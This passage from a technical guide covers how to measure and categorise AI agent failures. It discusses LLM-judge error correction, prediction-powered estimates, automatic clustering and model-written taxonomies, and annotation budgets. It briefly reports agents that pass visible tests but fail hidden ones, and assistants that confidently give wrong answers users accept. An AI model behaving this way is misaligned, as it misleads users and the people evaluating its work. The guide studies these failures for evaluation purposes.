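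The corrected figure therefore needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to calculate it. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and both error rates each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval.

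Low sensitivity is harder to deal with. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. In one dataset it flagged nothing, so the team learned almost nothing about the true rate. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The paper presents that range as an illustration, because the study measured sensitivity by kind of defect and not by case.

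### Comparing two systems

Correcting two systems' results with the same judge error rates can create a difference where there is none. Suppose 20% of the failures of both agent A and agent B contain a skipped check. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both agents, but its sensitivity is 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, perhaps because B explains its actions more clearly. The judge flags 16% of A's failures and 20% of B's. If the team corrects both figures with the rates measured on A, it will estimate 20% for A and 27% for B.

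Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can reverse the comparison between them. The study used models to judge answers to exam questions. It measured a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and the shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by *J*, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is poor.

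The judge used by Shi and colleagues labelled 9.6% of GPT-5.4's failures under one harness, and 4.9% under another, as cases where the model passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The difference may be real, or the judge may detect this problem more easily in one harness's traces. The 182 human-labelled traces cover six pairings of model and harness, or about 30 per pairing, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

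A simpler check is to calculate how large the judge's errors would have to be to erase a difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied this check to three comparisons between versions of a test, with differences of 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If the judge's rate could be off by 5 points in each version, only the 17-point difference would be certain to keep its direction.

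### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's labels on the whole pool with human labels on a random sample, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The basic estimate is

judge's rate on all cases + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

where a label is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge applies a category to 10% of the 5,000 failures. In a random sample of 200, people apply it to 26 traces (13%) and the judge to 18 (9%). The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low in the sample, so the estimate for the pool is 0.10 + 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.14, or about 700 failures.

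This correction is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's average error directly. It requires a random sample from the same pool, or a stratified sample with the correction calculated in each stratum and then weighted. The team must not have used the sampled traces to tune the judge, because the judge's errors on them would be unusually small and the correction would be too weak. The corrected counts estimate what human labelling would give, so if the gold labels are too generous, as a union of several annotators' labels tends to be, the corrected counts will be too high as well.

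The basic version can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether, because a poor judge adds noise. A weight λ between 0 and 1 solves this:

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the sample)

This gives the basic estimate of 0.14 when λ = 1, 0.135 when λ = 0.5, and the human rate of 0.13 when λ = 0.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of these methods. The table applies its formulas to 200 random human labels and a very large pool. The rare category is the one from the previous example, with a prevalence of 1.8%, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The common category has a prevalence of 14%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

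| Method | Standard error, rare category (points) | Standard error, common category (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.9 | 1.6 |

For the rare category, the Rogan–Gladen correction has three times the error of counting only the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same labels.

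Rogan–Gladen remains useful when the human labels come from a different set of items, such as an earlier batch of traces. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* used it because the 288 audited items were separate from the 300 for which it estimated a rate. The correction then assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both sets.

### How many human labels a judge is worth

The gain from a judge depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. Let *Y* be the human label, *J* the judge's label on the same trace and *m* the number of traces that people have labelled. If the pool is large, the judge's overall rate has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the weighted estimate is

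[Var(*Y*) + λ² Var(*J*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *J*)] / *m*

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *J*) / Var(*J*). Substituting that value gives

Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²) / *m*

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's labels. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(*Y*) / *m*, so the judge multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ².

Correlation equals Cohen's kappa if people and the judge apply the category at the same rate. Call that rate *p*, and let *a* be the share of traces on which both say yes. The share on which they agree is 1 − 2(*p* − *a*), and chance agreement is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Kappa is therefore (*a* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is also the correlation. If the two rates differ and kappa is positive, the correlation is higher than kappa, so using kappa in its place understates the gain.

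The variance is therefore multiplied by about 1 − κ², so *m* human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as about *m* / (1 − κ²) human labels alone. The table shows this equivalent number for 200 human labels with different judges.

| Kappa between judge and people | Best λ | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.51 | 270 | 204 |
| 0.77 | 490 | 435 |
| 0.90 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

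A judge with a kappa of 0.51, the level Shi and colleagues report, adds the equivalent of about 70 human labels. One with a kappa of 0.77, like MAST's, adds about 290. Without the weight, a judge with a kappa below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than the human labels alone, and one at 0.51 barely improves it.

These figures apply to one category at a time and require that category's own kappa, measured in the pool and not on an enriched test set. The gain shrinks for rare categories. In the example with a prevalence of 1.8%, the correlation is only 0.31, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 220 human labels alone. A random sample of 200 would contain three or four true cases, too few to estimate either the correlation or the prevalence well. For such a category, the judge is more useful if people read all 300 traces it flagged and a random sample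 of the rest.

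## Automatic clustering and model-written taxonomies

An LLM judge applies categories that are already defined. Software can also create the categories, by clustering failures with similar text or by prompting a language model to read failures and propose a list of them. Shi and colleagues had models write and cluster notes on failed traces, then had people test the resulting categories. Other teams leave people out of some or all of these steps.

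### Embedding and clustering

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Programs usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and a language model then reads a few members of each group and writes a name and description for the group.

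*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that does this for every step of every run, including messages and tool calls. Its simplest mode uses k-means, an algorithm that divides the vectors into a preset number of groups, each around its own average. New steps join the group with the nearest average. The language model only names the groups, so the method is cheap enough to use on millions of steps. However, it groups ordinary steps along with faulty ones. Opening a refund policy looks the same in a successful run as in a failed one, so someone still has to work out which groups are related to failure.

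### Why clusters follow the topic

Most of the text in a failed trace is about the task, and the error may take up a single line. Suppose the topic accounts for 80% of a vector's squared length and the error for 20%, and that the directions for different topics and errors are all at right angles to each other. Two coding failures with different errors then have a similarity of 0.8, while a coding failure and a customer-service failure with the same error have only 0.2. Clustering the invented pool by these similarities would mostly reproduce its strata.

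*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports a case in which BERTopic, a widely used program for finding topics in text, grouped explanations of robot failures and produced a cluster with the keywords "bread", "slice", "toaster" and "loaf". The keywords describe what the robot was making, not what it did wrong. A language model named the cluster "Robot action errors", which would fit almost any robot failure.

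One remedy is to embed a description of the error. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, then embeds this description together with the question, so the topic still has some influence on the clusters. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later system for agents, embeds only a model's account of the failure: what went wrong, at what stage, under what condition, and what would have corrected it.

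*ProbeAgent* also subtracts the average vector of all failures from each one, because descriptions of failures tend to resemble one another. Suppose a component that all descriptions share makes up 60% of each vector's squared length, the particular error 30% and incidental details 10%. Before the subtraction, two descriptions of the same error have a similarity of 0.9, and two descriptions of different errors have a similarity of 0.6. Afterwards, the similarities are 0.75 and 0, which makes it much easier to choose a cut-off.

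When the input to clustering is a model-written description of each failure, the model has done the open coding before clustering starts. If a description attributes a failure to the wrong step, that failure will probably end up in the wrong cluster.

*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, giving little weight to the text. Most of its clusters include tasks from more than one benchmark, so they don't simply follow the subject. But the same models can fail two tasks for different reasons. The clusters also overlap heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.119, on a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping groups. The study checked this score by scrambling the models' results while keeping the cluster labels fixed. That is a weak test, because labels fitted to one set of results will usually fit a scrambled set worse, even if the original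 clusters were only noise.

A team can also tell a language model what to ignore. The prompt in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a model to group failures by reusable mechanism rather than by wording, subject or the names involved. It also requires that someone who has never seen the example be able to produce more failures of the same kind from the description alone.

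### How the number of clusters is chosen

With k-means, the team picks the number of clusters directly. Other algorithms derive it from a different setting, so the team still controls the number, but less obviously. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) grouped short failure titles by merging the closest pairs of clusters until the average distance between any two exceeded 0.35. This merged titles such as "Lack of Final Answer" and "Missing Final Answer". It also produced a few large clusters and many with only one to three titles. The results were sensitive to both the distance limit and the embedding model.

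Changing the limit cannot repair a poor measure of similarity. Take three notes from the invented pool:

- **A:** a coding agent submits its work without running the tests.
- **B:** a customer-service agent gives a refund without opening the policy.
- **C:** a coding agent runs the tests, sees two fail and submits anyway.

The human team put A and B under "check not made" and C under "failed check ignored". Suppose an embedding model places A and C closest, at a distance of 0.25, because both mention tests. A and B are 0.45 apart, and B and C are 0.55 apart. The table shows how the merging procedure groups them.

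| Distance limit | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | A, B and C each on their own |
| 0.35 | A with C; B on its own |
| 0.55 | A, B and C together |

No limit produces the grouping that the team wanted.

*ProbeAgent* uses a language model to judge whether pairs of failures share a mechanism, and sets two similarity thresholds from those judgements. The system accepts pairs above the upper threshold, where the model labels at least 90% of a test sample "same". It rejects pairs below the lower threshold, where the model labels at least 98% "different". Between the thresholds, the model compares each failure only with its 15 nearest neighbours. The study's 1,244 failures form about 773,000 pairs, but this rule requires at most 18,660 judgements beyond the test sample.

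Pairwise links can still form chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. *ProbeAgent* therefore splits a group unless the average similarity within it exceeds its highest similarity to any outside failure by a set margin. A model then writes a description that must fit every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group.

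The study produced 536 descriptions, or one for every 2.3 failures. One covers agents that hand a customer over to a human and then omit the required closing actions. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. The descriptions are mostly accurate, but 536 categories are far too many for a codebook, and someone would still have to decide which distinctions matter for repair.

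### Slice discovery for classifiers

Researchers clustered the errors of image classifiers before language-model agents became common. They looked for slices, which are groups of inputs with a shared feature that a classifier handles unusually badly, such as photographs taken at night. In 2022 Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced Domino, which embeds images and text in the same space so that it can find a slice and suggest a phrase to describe it. They tested it on 1,235 cases with a known slice, covering photographs, medical images and medical time series. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

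Finding a slice is useful only if people can interpret it. In 2023 Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and asked them where an object detection model was failing. The slices helped more than a simple baseline, but participants struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a group of images.

A slice also differs from a failure category because it describes which inputs cause trouble, not what the system does wrong with them. If a system fails on photographs taken at night, developers might collect more of those photographs. But if an agent fails on tasks that involve refunds, developers still need to find out whether it skipped the policy or misread it.

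### A test with known failure patterns

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether discovery methods can recover known failure patterns. They started from an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's weaknesses, which had not improved the accuracy of people working with the model. One possible explanation was that the model's errors had no pattern to teach.

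To check, they used two datasets with human labels for the subject of each question. The first was the mathematics and health sections of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The second was MathCAMPS, which links 4,900 school mathematics problems to the skills they require. A subject or skill counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, covering 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%.

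The researchers then tried four methods on seven combinations of model and dataset. Another model, o3-mini, scored how well each known pattern matched the closest description a method had produced, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its scores on one method's output were close to a person's (weighted kappa 0.84). The table gives the range of average scores.

| Method | How it works | Score |
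|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads all the wrong answers and describes what they share | 2.9–4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o describes how wrong answers differ from correct ones | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters embeddings, then refines each description with counterexamples | 2.4–3.1 |
| Mapper graphs | Merges neighbouring regions of the embedding space where errors are concentrated | 1.7–4.5 |

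Descriptions that scored 4 were generally usable, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. Direct prompting, the simplest method, did best overall, and IntegrAI, the method from the earlier teaching study, never scored much above 3. Mapper graphs, tested on six of the seven combinations, got the best score on MMLU mathematics and the worst on health. Giving the methods the model's reasoning as well as the questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. In some of the cases where it hurt, the descriptions shifted towards general remarks about how complex a problem was.

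These results are discouraging for embedding methods, because the known patterns were subjects and skills, which should be easier to find in a question's text than the mechanism of an error. The scores also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method that added twenty false ones would not score lower.

Imperfect descriptions may still have some use. Stringham and colleagues taught IntegrAI's descriptions to 20 people, and 18 of them got better at predicting when the model would fail. But the participants answered the same questions before and after, and there was no untaught comparison group. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit the questions.

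### ErrorMap, stage by stage

ErrorMap, a method by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, replaces clustering with a language model that reads errors and writes categories. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the language model and applied the method to 83 models and 35 datasets to produce ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories with subcategories.

1. **Diagnose each wrong answer.** The model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, with a quotation as evidence. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label.
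2. **Write the categories.** The model receives a batch of labels, with the number of times each occurred, and proposes categories. It revises them as it sees further batches, then reviews the final list for overlap.
3. **Assign the errors.** The model puts each label into one category or "other".
4. **Repeat within each category.** The same procedure divides a category into subcategories until further division seems pointless or the team stops it.

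In one example, a user asks what the drug Tasmar contains. The answer names the active ingredient and explains what the drug does but leaves out the inactive ingredients. The first stage labels this "Omission of Required Ingredient List", which fits the category "Missing Required Element".

Building the categories from the labels alone keeps the input short, but a misleading label cannot be corrected later from the evidence. The prompt also calls for categories that name a skill the model failed to show, so the taxonomy will look like a list of skills regardless of what caused the errors.

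Most of the validation relied on another model, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted about 91% of the first-stage diagnoses, but it saw each diagnosis before judging it, which makes acceptance more likely. To test the categories, the researchers gave it an error and two categories, the assigned one and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one about 92% of the time. This test is easy because the random alternative is seldom similar to the assigned category. If a category has two close neighbours among the other 16, the alternative will be one of them only an eighth of the time. *ProbeAgent* gave its human annotators a harder test by using similar categories as alternatives.

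Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared ErrorMap with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The overall proportions were similar, although ErrorMap split one of the manual categories in two and had no "other" category. As with Xia's rules, the totals can be similar even when the two methods label individual errors differently.

The published ranking is also inconsistent. The main list, meant to run from most to least common, starts with logical reasoning errors, but these rank third in the detailed figures, at 9.1%, behind missing elements at 15.6% and misinterpreted specifications at 11.5%.

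Building ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 model calls, slightly more than one for each of the roughly 7,000 sampled errors. This took about three hours because most of the calls could run at the same time. Long agent traces would cost more per call.

### A taxonomy written for one system

ErrorAtlas is meant to be a general taxonomy. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that each agent system needs its own taxonomy, because no one writing a general one can anticipate the system's roles, tools and subject matter. Their software, AdaMAST, reads a system's traces and writes the categories without people writing any categories or labelling any traces. It places the categories under three fixed headings: failures of the system as a whole, failures of a particular role, and failures of knowledge about the domain.

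Before AdaMAST accepts a list of categories, four models label five new traces separately and discuss their differences. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the software merges, adds or redefines categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Stopping at a target inflates agreement for models as it does for people. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test shows that models can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct.

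A panel of models labelled 117 research traces from TRAIL twice, once with TRAIL's own 20 hand-made categories and once with AdaMAST's model-written ones. Kappa with human experts' labels was 0.516 for TRAIL's categories and 0.682 for AdaMAST's. The experts had used TRAIL's categories, which should have given TRAIL's an advantage.

This is the best evidence here that a model can write a usable codebook, but it has limits. The comparison covers broad areas of failure, not individual categories. Models applied both lists, so the result may partly reflect that models apply model-written definitions more easily. TRAIL is also a weak baseline because some of its categories overlap, as Madvil and colleagues pointed out.

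### When two models do the labelling

Agreement between models has become a common substitute for agreement between people. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used it with people supervising. They studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They first read conversations themselves, guided by a model's rough labels, and defined eight categories of failure that users do not visibly react to. In "the confidence trap", for example, the system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

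Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their labels and revised their guidelines over several rounds. The two researchers studied the results and told the models which strategies to try. In the version the researchers chose, three models first tag each turn with any of 63 signals that apply, such as a user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then receive only a short report of those signals. The table compares this version with two alternatives on 10,000 conversations.

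| What the two models read | Kappa for whether there was a failure and whether it was visible | Kappa for the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Signal report only | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Conversation only | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Agreement was highest, at 0.84, when neither annotator saw the conversation. Both were interpreting the same short summary, so they had little to disagree about, and neither could see any signal the summary omitted. The score therefore measures consistency rather than accuracy.

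Opus labelled 100,000 conversations and found failures in 62,557. The user gave no visible sign of a problem in 79% of these and a visible sign in 12%, while 9% were mixed. This supports the earlier warning about relying on complaints to find failures, but the share with no visible sign depends on the length of the conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and so never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%.

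Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Nearly all the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because the people who wrote those messages never saw the new answers.

Two models agreed much less in Huang, Cheng and colleagues' *BenchTrace* (2026), a dataset of 1,821 agent runs on six kinds of task. Fixed rules produced a draft, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash revised separately, marking where each failure occurred and its type. A human expert then settled conflicts over the most important failures. The table gives the models' agreement before the expert's review.

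| Task | Possible kinds of failure | Average steps per run | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid navigation) | 9 | 107 | 0.230 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 6 | 96 | 0.297 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 9 | 44 | 0.403 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 7 | 0.433 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 15 | 83 | 0.525 |
| Bundled web shopping | 7 | 6 | 0.641 |

These figures are low even though the models started from the same draft and the calculation included only failures that both had marked as central. The researchers attribute the two lowest figures to more complex taxonomies. The number of categories doesn't support this, since ScienceWorld has the most categories but the second-highest kappa. Long runs may be part of the explanation, but they don't explain ScienceWorld's kappa either.

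The gap between 0.84 and 0.23 is weak evidence of which models are better annotators. A fairer comparison uses the WildChat study's two models when they had to categorise failures from the conversation itself. Their kappa was 0.52, well within the *BenchTrace* range.

### How the automatic routes compare with human-led coding

Automatic methods have a clear advantage in coverage. A random sample of 200 traces has a 37% chance of missing a category that makes up 0.5% of failures, but the invented pool contains 25 such cases, and a model can read all of them. The resulting taxonomy can still omit a rare category. The algorithm in *ProbeLLM* looks for dense regions and discards outliers as noise, which can easily include rare failures. ErrorMap can lose rare failures when it consolidates labels into a short list.

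Results vary across reruns, and diagnoses of individual errors vary more than categories do. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt ErrorAtlas with a larger sample and a reworded prompt, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and half the original sample, only 52% did. The researchers also read 100 pairs of error labels produced by different prompts, and in 25 pairs the labels described different errors. *TRUE* (2026), which looks for patterns in reasoning failures, compared the lists it produced from samples of different sizes. The overlap, measured as shared items divided by all the items on either list, was at least 0.59. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.59 means that about three quarters of the items on each list also appear on the other.

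AdaMAST's categories for six domains had an average overlap of only 0.14, which Cemri and colleagues take as evidence that the software adapts to each domain. Some of the difference could come from variation between runs, so overlap figures like this need a baseline, such as the overlap between two runs on the same domain. Human-led coding has the same problem, since Glaser did not expect two analysts to arrive at the same categories.

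Neither people nor models can prove what caused an error just by reading, but automation makes a suspected cause easier to test. *ProbeAgent* builds at least three new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. If the agent stopped before saving a CSV file, a new task might ask for a JSON file from a database. The system calls the error a general behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks. This standard is lenient because the error only has to occur in one of three attempts at a task to count. An error that happens in 30% of attempts would appear in 66% of tasks. Because every new task contains the suspected trigger, a recurrence shows that the agent repeats the error but not that the trigger causes it.

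A taxonomy's usefulness for repair is easier to measure, because a program can check whether the repaired agent solves more tasks. Cemri and colleagues had agents pause during software repairs and check their own work against a list of failures. They compared AdaMAST's list with the hand-built MAST.

| Guidance for the check | Claude Code, tasks solved | SWE-agent, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 50% |
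| Free-text reflection | not tested | 60% |
| MAST | 67.3% | 68% |
| AdaMAST | 70.7% | 70% |

Both lists helped, but the difference between them is small, so having a list of named failures seems to matter more here than who wrote it. The difference is one task out of 50 for SWE-agent and about five sessions out of 150 for Claude Code. When the researchers used the lists to guide an automatic redesign of an agent for olympiad problems, the results were 91.9% with AdaMAST, 89.5% with MAST and 87.9% with free-text feedback. Each figure comes from a single redesign, so another attempt might rank the three differently.

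Automatic methods are usually much faster. Experts read for more than 120 hours to build MAST, while ErrorMap ran in three hours, although it mostly diagnosed single answers rather than long traces. Automatic methods also differ in how much work they must repeat when a team revises its categories. Dar notes that a program can reassign cases by embedding or text pattern with little computation, but a language model has to read everything again. Since criteria drift makes revisions likely, a team could use embeddings or patterns for early exploration and have a language model read all the cases once the codebook is stable.

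### The case for full automation and the reply to it

Scale is the most obvious argument for removing people altogether. A team that evaluates a new version of its agent every week cannot spend 120 hours reading traces each time. A model can also apply the same standards to every trace without getting tired. Models are improving too, and human annotators already need their help with some material. Potts and Sudhof found that a thorough review of a single conversation could require extensive research, because users asked about difficult code or switched between languages.

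Consistency between models can be misleading, though, because models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question on 20% of traces. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of traces and are both wrong on 4%. If they make three quarters of their mistakes on the same traces, they agree on 90% and are both wrong on 15%, although each model's accuracy is still 80%.

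The AdaMAST study provides some evidence of this. When four copies of GPT-5.4 replaced a panel of models from different companies, kappa with the human labels fell from 0.682 to 0.625. The drop is modest, and a mixed panel does not rule out mistakes that all current models make. Potts and Sudhof expected their model annotators to be reliable because these were much more capable than the models in WildChat. A team that uses the newest model to diagnose its own failures does not have that advantage.

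A deeper problem with full automation is that it lacks an outside standard. If one model writes the categories, a second assigns them and a third approves the result, no step would reveal a kind of failure that all three overlook. People have blind spots too, and they tend to accept a model's suggestions once they have seen them, but people who read traces before seeing the model's categories provide an independent check. Full automation is easiest to defend when the categories are used to repair agents, because a reliable test program can also provide an independent check. If agents solve more tasks with a model-written list, the list is useful even if some of its categories are odd. However, a higher pass rate does not show that the category counts are right, so estimates of how common each failure is still need human labels on a random sample.

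Few studies directly compare the two approaches. The TRAIL comparison used models to apply both lists, and the MMLU-Pro comparison covered only totals. A better experiment would give the same random sample of agent failures to a human team and an automatic method, freeze both codebooks, and have new annotators apply each to unseen traces. It would also repeat both processes from the start, because it is hard to judge how stable a model-written taxonomy is without knowing how much two human-led ones would differ.

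## What annotation costs and how to divide a budget

An expert usually needs 15 to 40 minutes to read and label one failed agent trace. The table lists the effort that researchers have reported.

| Study | Traces | Reported effort | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRx* | 170 | 20 to 24 minutes per trace, 62.5 hours in total | Probably the extra labels on 30 traces, and relabelling |
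| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours for three people | Whether the hours include discussion and cross-checking |
| Deshpande and colleagues, TRAIL | 148 | 30 to 40 minutes per trace, plus about 80 for checking; pay of $12.66 per trace | Checking facts outside the trace |
| Cemri and colleagues, building MAST | 150 | Over 20 hours for each of six people | How many traces each person read |
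| Cemri and colleagues, testing MAST | 15 | About 10 hours settling disagreements | The labelling itself |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 289 | 31 minutes per long trace and 14 per short one; 346 hours for three people | Recruiting and screening the annotators |

None of these figures lists training as a separate item, and some of the totals are probably too low. The *AgentRx* total equals the time needed to read each trace once at the reported speeds. But three people labelled 30 of the traces, and the 60 extra readings would add about 22 hours, or a third of the total.

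Zhang and colleagues first divided the Who&When traces equally among three experts, so each labelled about 61, and the total of 84.3 hours comes to 27 minutes per trace. *MAADBench* (2026), which introduces a dataset of puzzle-solving runs and compares labelling costs, mistakenly describes all three experts as labelling every trace, which would mean 9 minutes per reading. Its estimate of $9.20 per trace at $20 an hour is still right, because it uses the total hours.

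The MAST figure can't be converted into a time per trace, because the experts would have spent about 8 minutes on each trace if all six read all 150, and about 48 minutes if they divided them.

Checking can cost more than labelling. For TRAIL, four rounds of checking brought the total time to 110 to 120 minutes per trace, or about $38 at $20 an hour. Reviewers went through 63 of these traces and changed about one logged operation per trace. If that review took the usual 80 minutes per trace, each correction would have taken well over an hour.

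Annotation time also depends on what the codebook requires annotators to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an agent fails to find something on the web, annotators have to visit the same sites to see whether the information was there. Deshpande and colleagues did not check outside facts and note that doing so would have taken longer. A codebook that separates "the source lacked the answer" from "the agent overlooked it" therefore takes longer to apply than one that combines them.

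Short traces take more time per step to annotate than long ones. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, the long traces averaged 33 steps and the short ones 8, but the short ones took nearly half as long to annotate. Those averages would fit about 9 minutes per trace to understand the task, plus 40 seconds per step.

These times assume selective reading. TRAIL's research traces average about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would take roughly 15 hours to read in full. Annotators took 30 minutes, so they must have skipped most of the text, though much of it is probably repetition in the logs.

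### A cost formula

The hours of human work are approximately

[*t*(*n* + *d*) + *gd* + *ur*] / 60

where *t* is the minutes needed to read and label a trace, *n* is the number of traces, and *d* is the number that a second person also labels. Discussion takes *g* minutes per double-labelled trace, counting everyone's time. After a definition changes, annotators recheck *r* traces for *u* minutes each.

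At 22 minutes per trace, reading all 5,000 failures in the invented pool would take about 1,830 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Reading 200 takes 73 hours, and labelling 50 of them a second time adds 18 hours.

Discussion time is harder to predict. At the MAST rate of 40 minutes per trace, discussing 50 traces would take 33 hours, which is longer than the second labelling. But the MAST discussions took place while the definitions were still changing. Once the codebook is frozen, annotators only need to discuss the traces they disagree on, so an average of 10 minutes across all 50 traces is plausible, which adds 8 hours. Rechecking 30 traces for 10 minutes each adds another 5 hours. The total is about 105 hours, and the first reading makes up 70% of it.

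An LLM judge adds a cost in money:

total cost = hourly pay × hours + price per call × number of calls

The MAST judge, which used OpenAI's o1, cost an average of $1.80 per trace, with averages for individual agent systems ranging from $0.37 to $4.14. At $1.80, one pass over the invented pool would cost $9,000. Shi and colleagues ran 14 rounds of tuning on 182 traces, which would cost about $4,600 at the same price. Newer models may be much cheaper, so a team should first measure the cost on a few of its own traces.

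Whether the judge is worth the money depends on how well it agrees with people and what their time costs. For a prevalence estimate based on 200 human labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.77 is worth about 290 more labels, or 107 hours of reading. At $20 an hour, that would cost $2,100, so hiring people would be cheaper than running the judge for $9,000. At $100 an hour, the judge would be slightly cheaper. A judge with a kappa of 0.51 saves only about 26 hours, and labelling 60 new traces to tune its prompt would take 22 of those hours.

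For this purpose, running the better judge on 2,000 random traces instead of the whole pool would cost $3,600 and keep roughly four fifths of the benefit. Labelling the whole pool makes more sense if the team also wants to look up individual failures by category.

### Four ways to spend 120 hours

A budget of 120 hours is enough for about 327 readings at 22 minutes each, if the team does nothing else. The table shows four ways to divide it. The last two assume that the failures come from two agents the team wants to compare.

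| | Discovery | Estimation | Comparison, people only | Comparison with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces for building the codebook | 240 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Traces for tuning the judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Random traces labelled with the frozen codebook | 0 | 200 | 120 per agent | 90 per agent |
| Second or third labels | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Hours of reading | 99 | 106 | 114 | 114 |
| Hours left for everything else | 21 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

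**Discovery.** Reading more traces matters most. A random sample of 240 traces has a 91% chance of including a category that makes up 1% of failures, compared with 33% for a sample of 40. The 30 extra labels allow three codebook rounds like those for MAST, in which three people label five traces per round. If discussion takes 10 hours, 11 hours remain for rechecking, enough for 66 traces at 10 minutes each. This plan suits a team that knows little about its failures and wants to choose what to repair.

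**Estimation.** For a category with a prevalence of about 15%, 200 random traces give a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. If the 50 readings used for second labels went to new traces instead, the margin would fall only to 4.4 points, and the team would have no evidence that a second person could apply the codebook. Labelling every trace twice would be too much, because the same 250 readings would cover only 125 traces and the margin would grow to 6.2 points.

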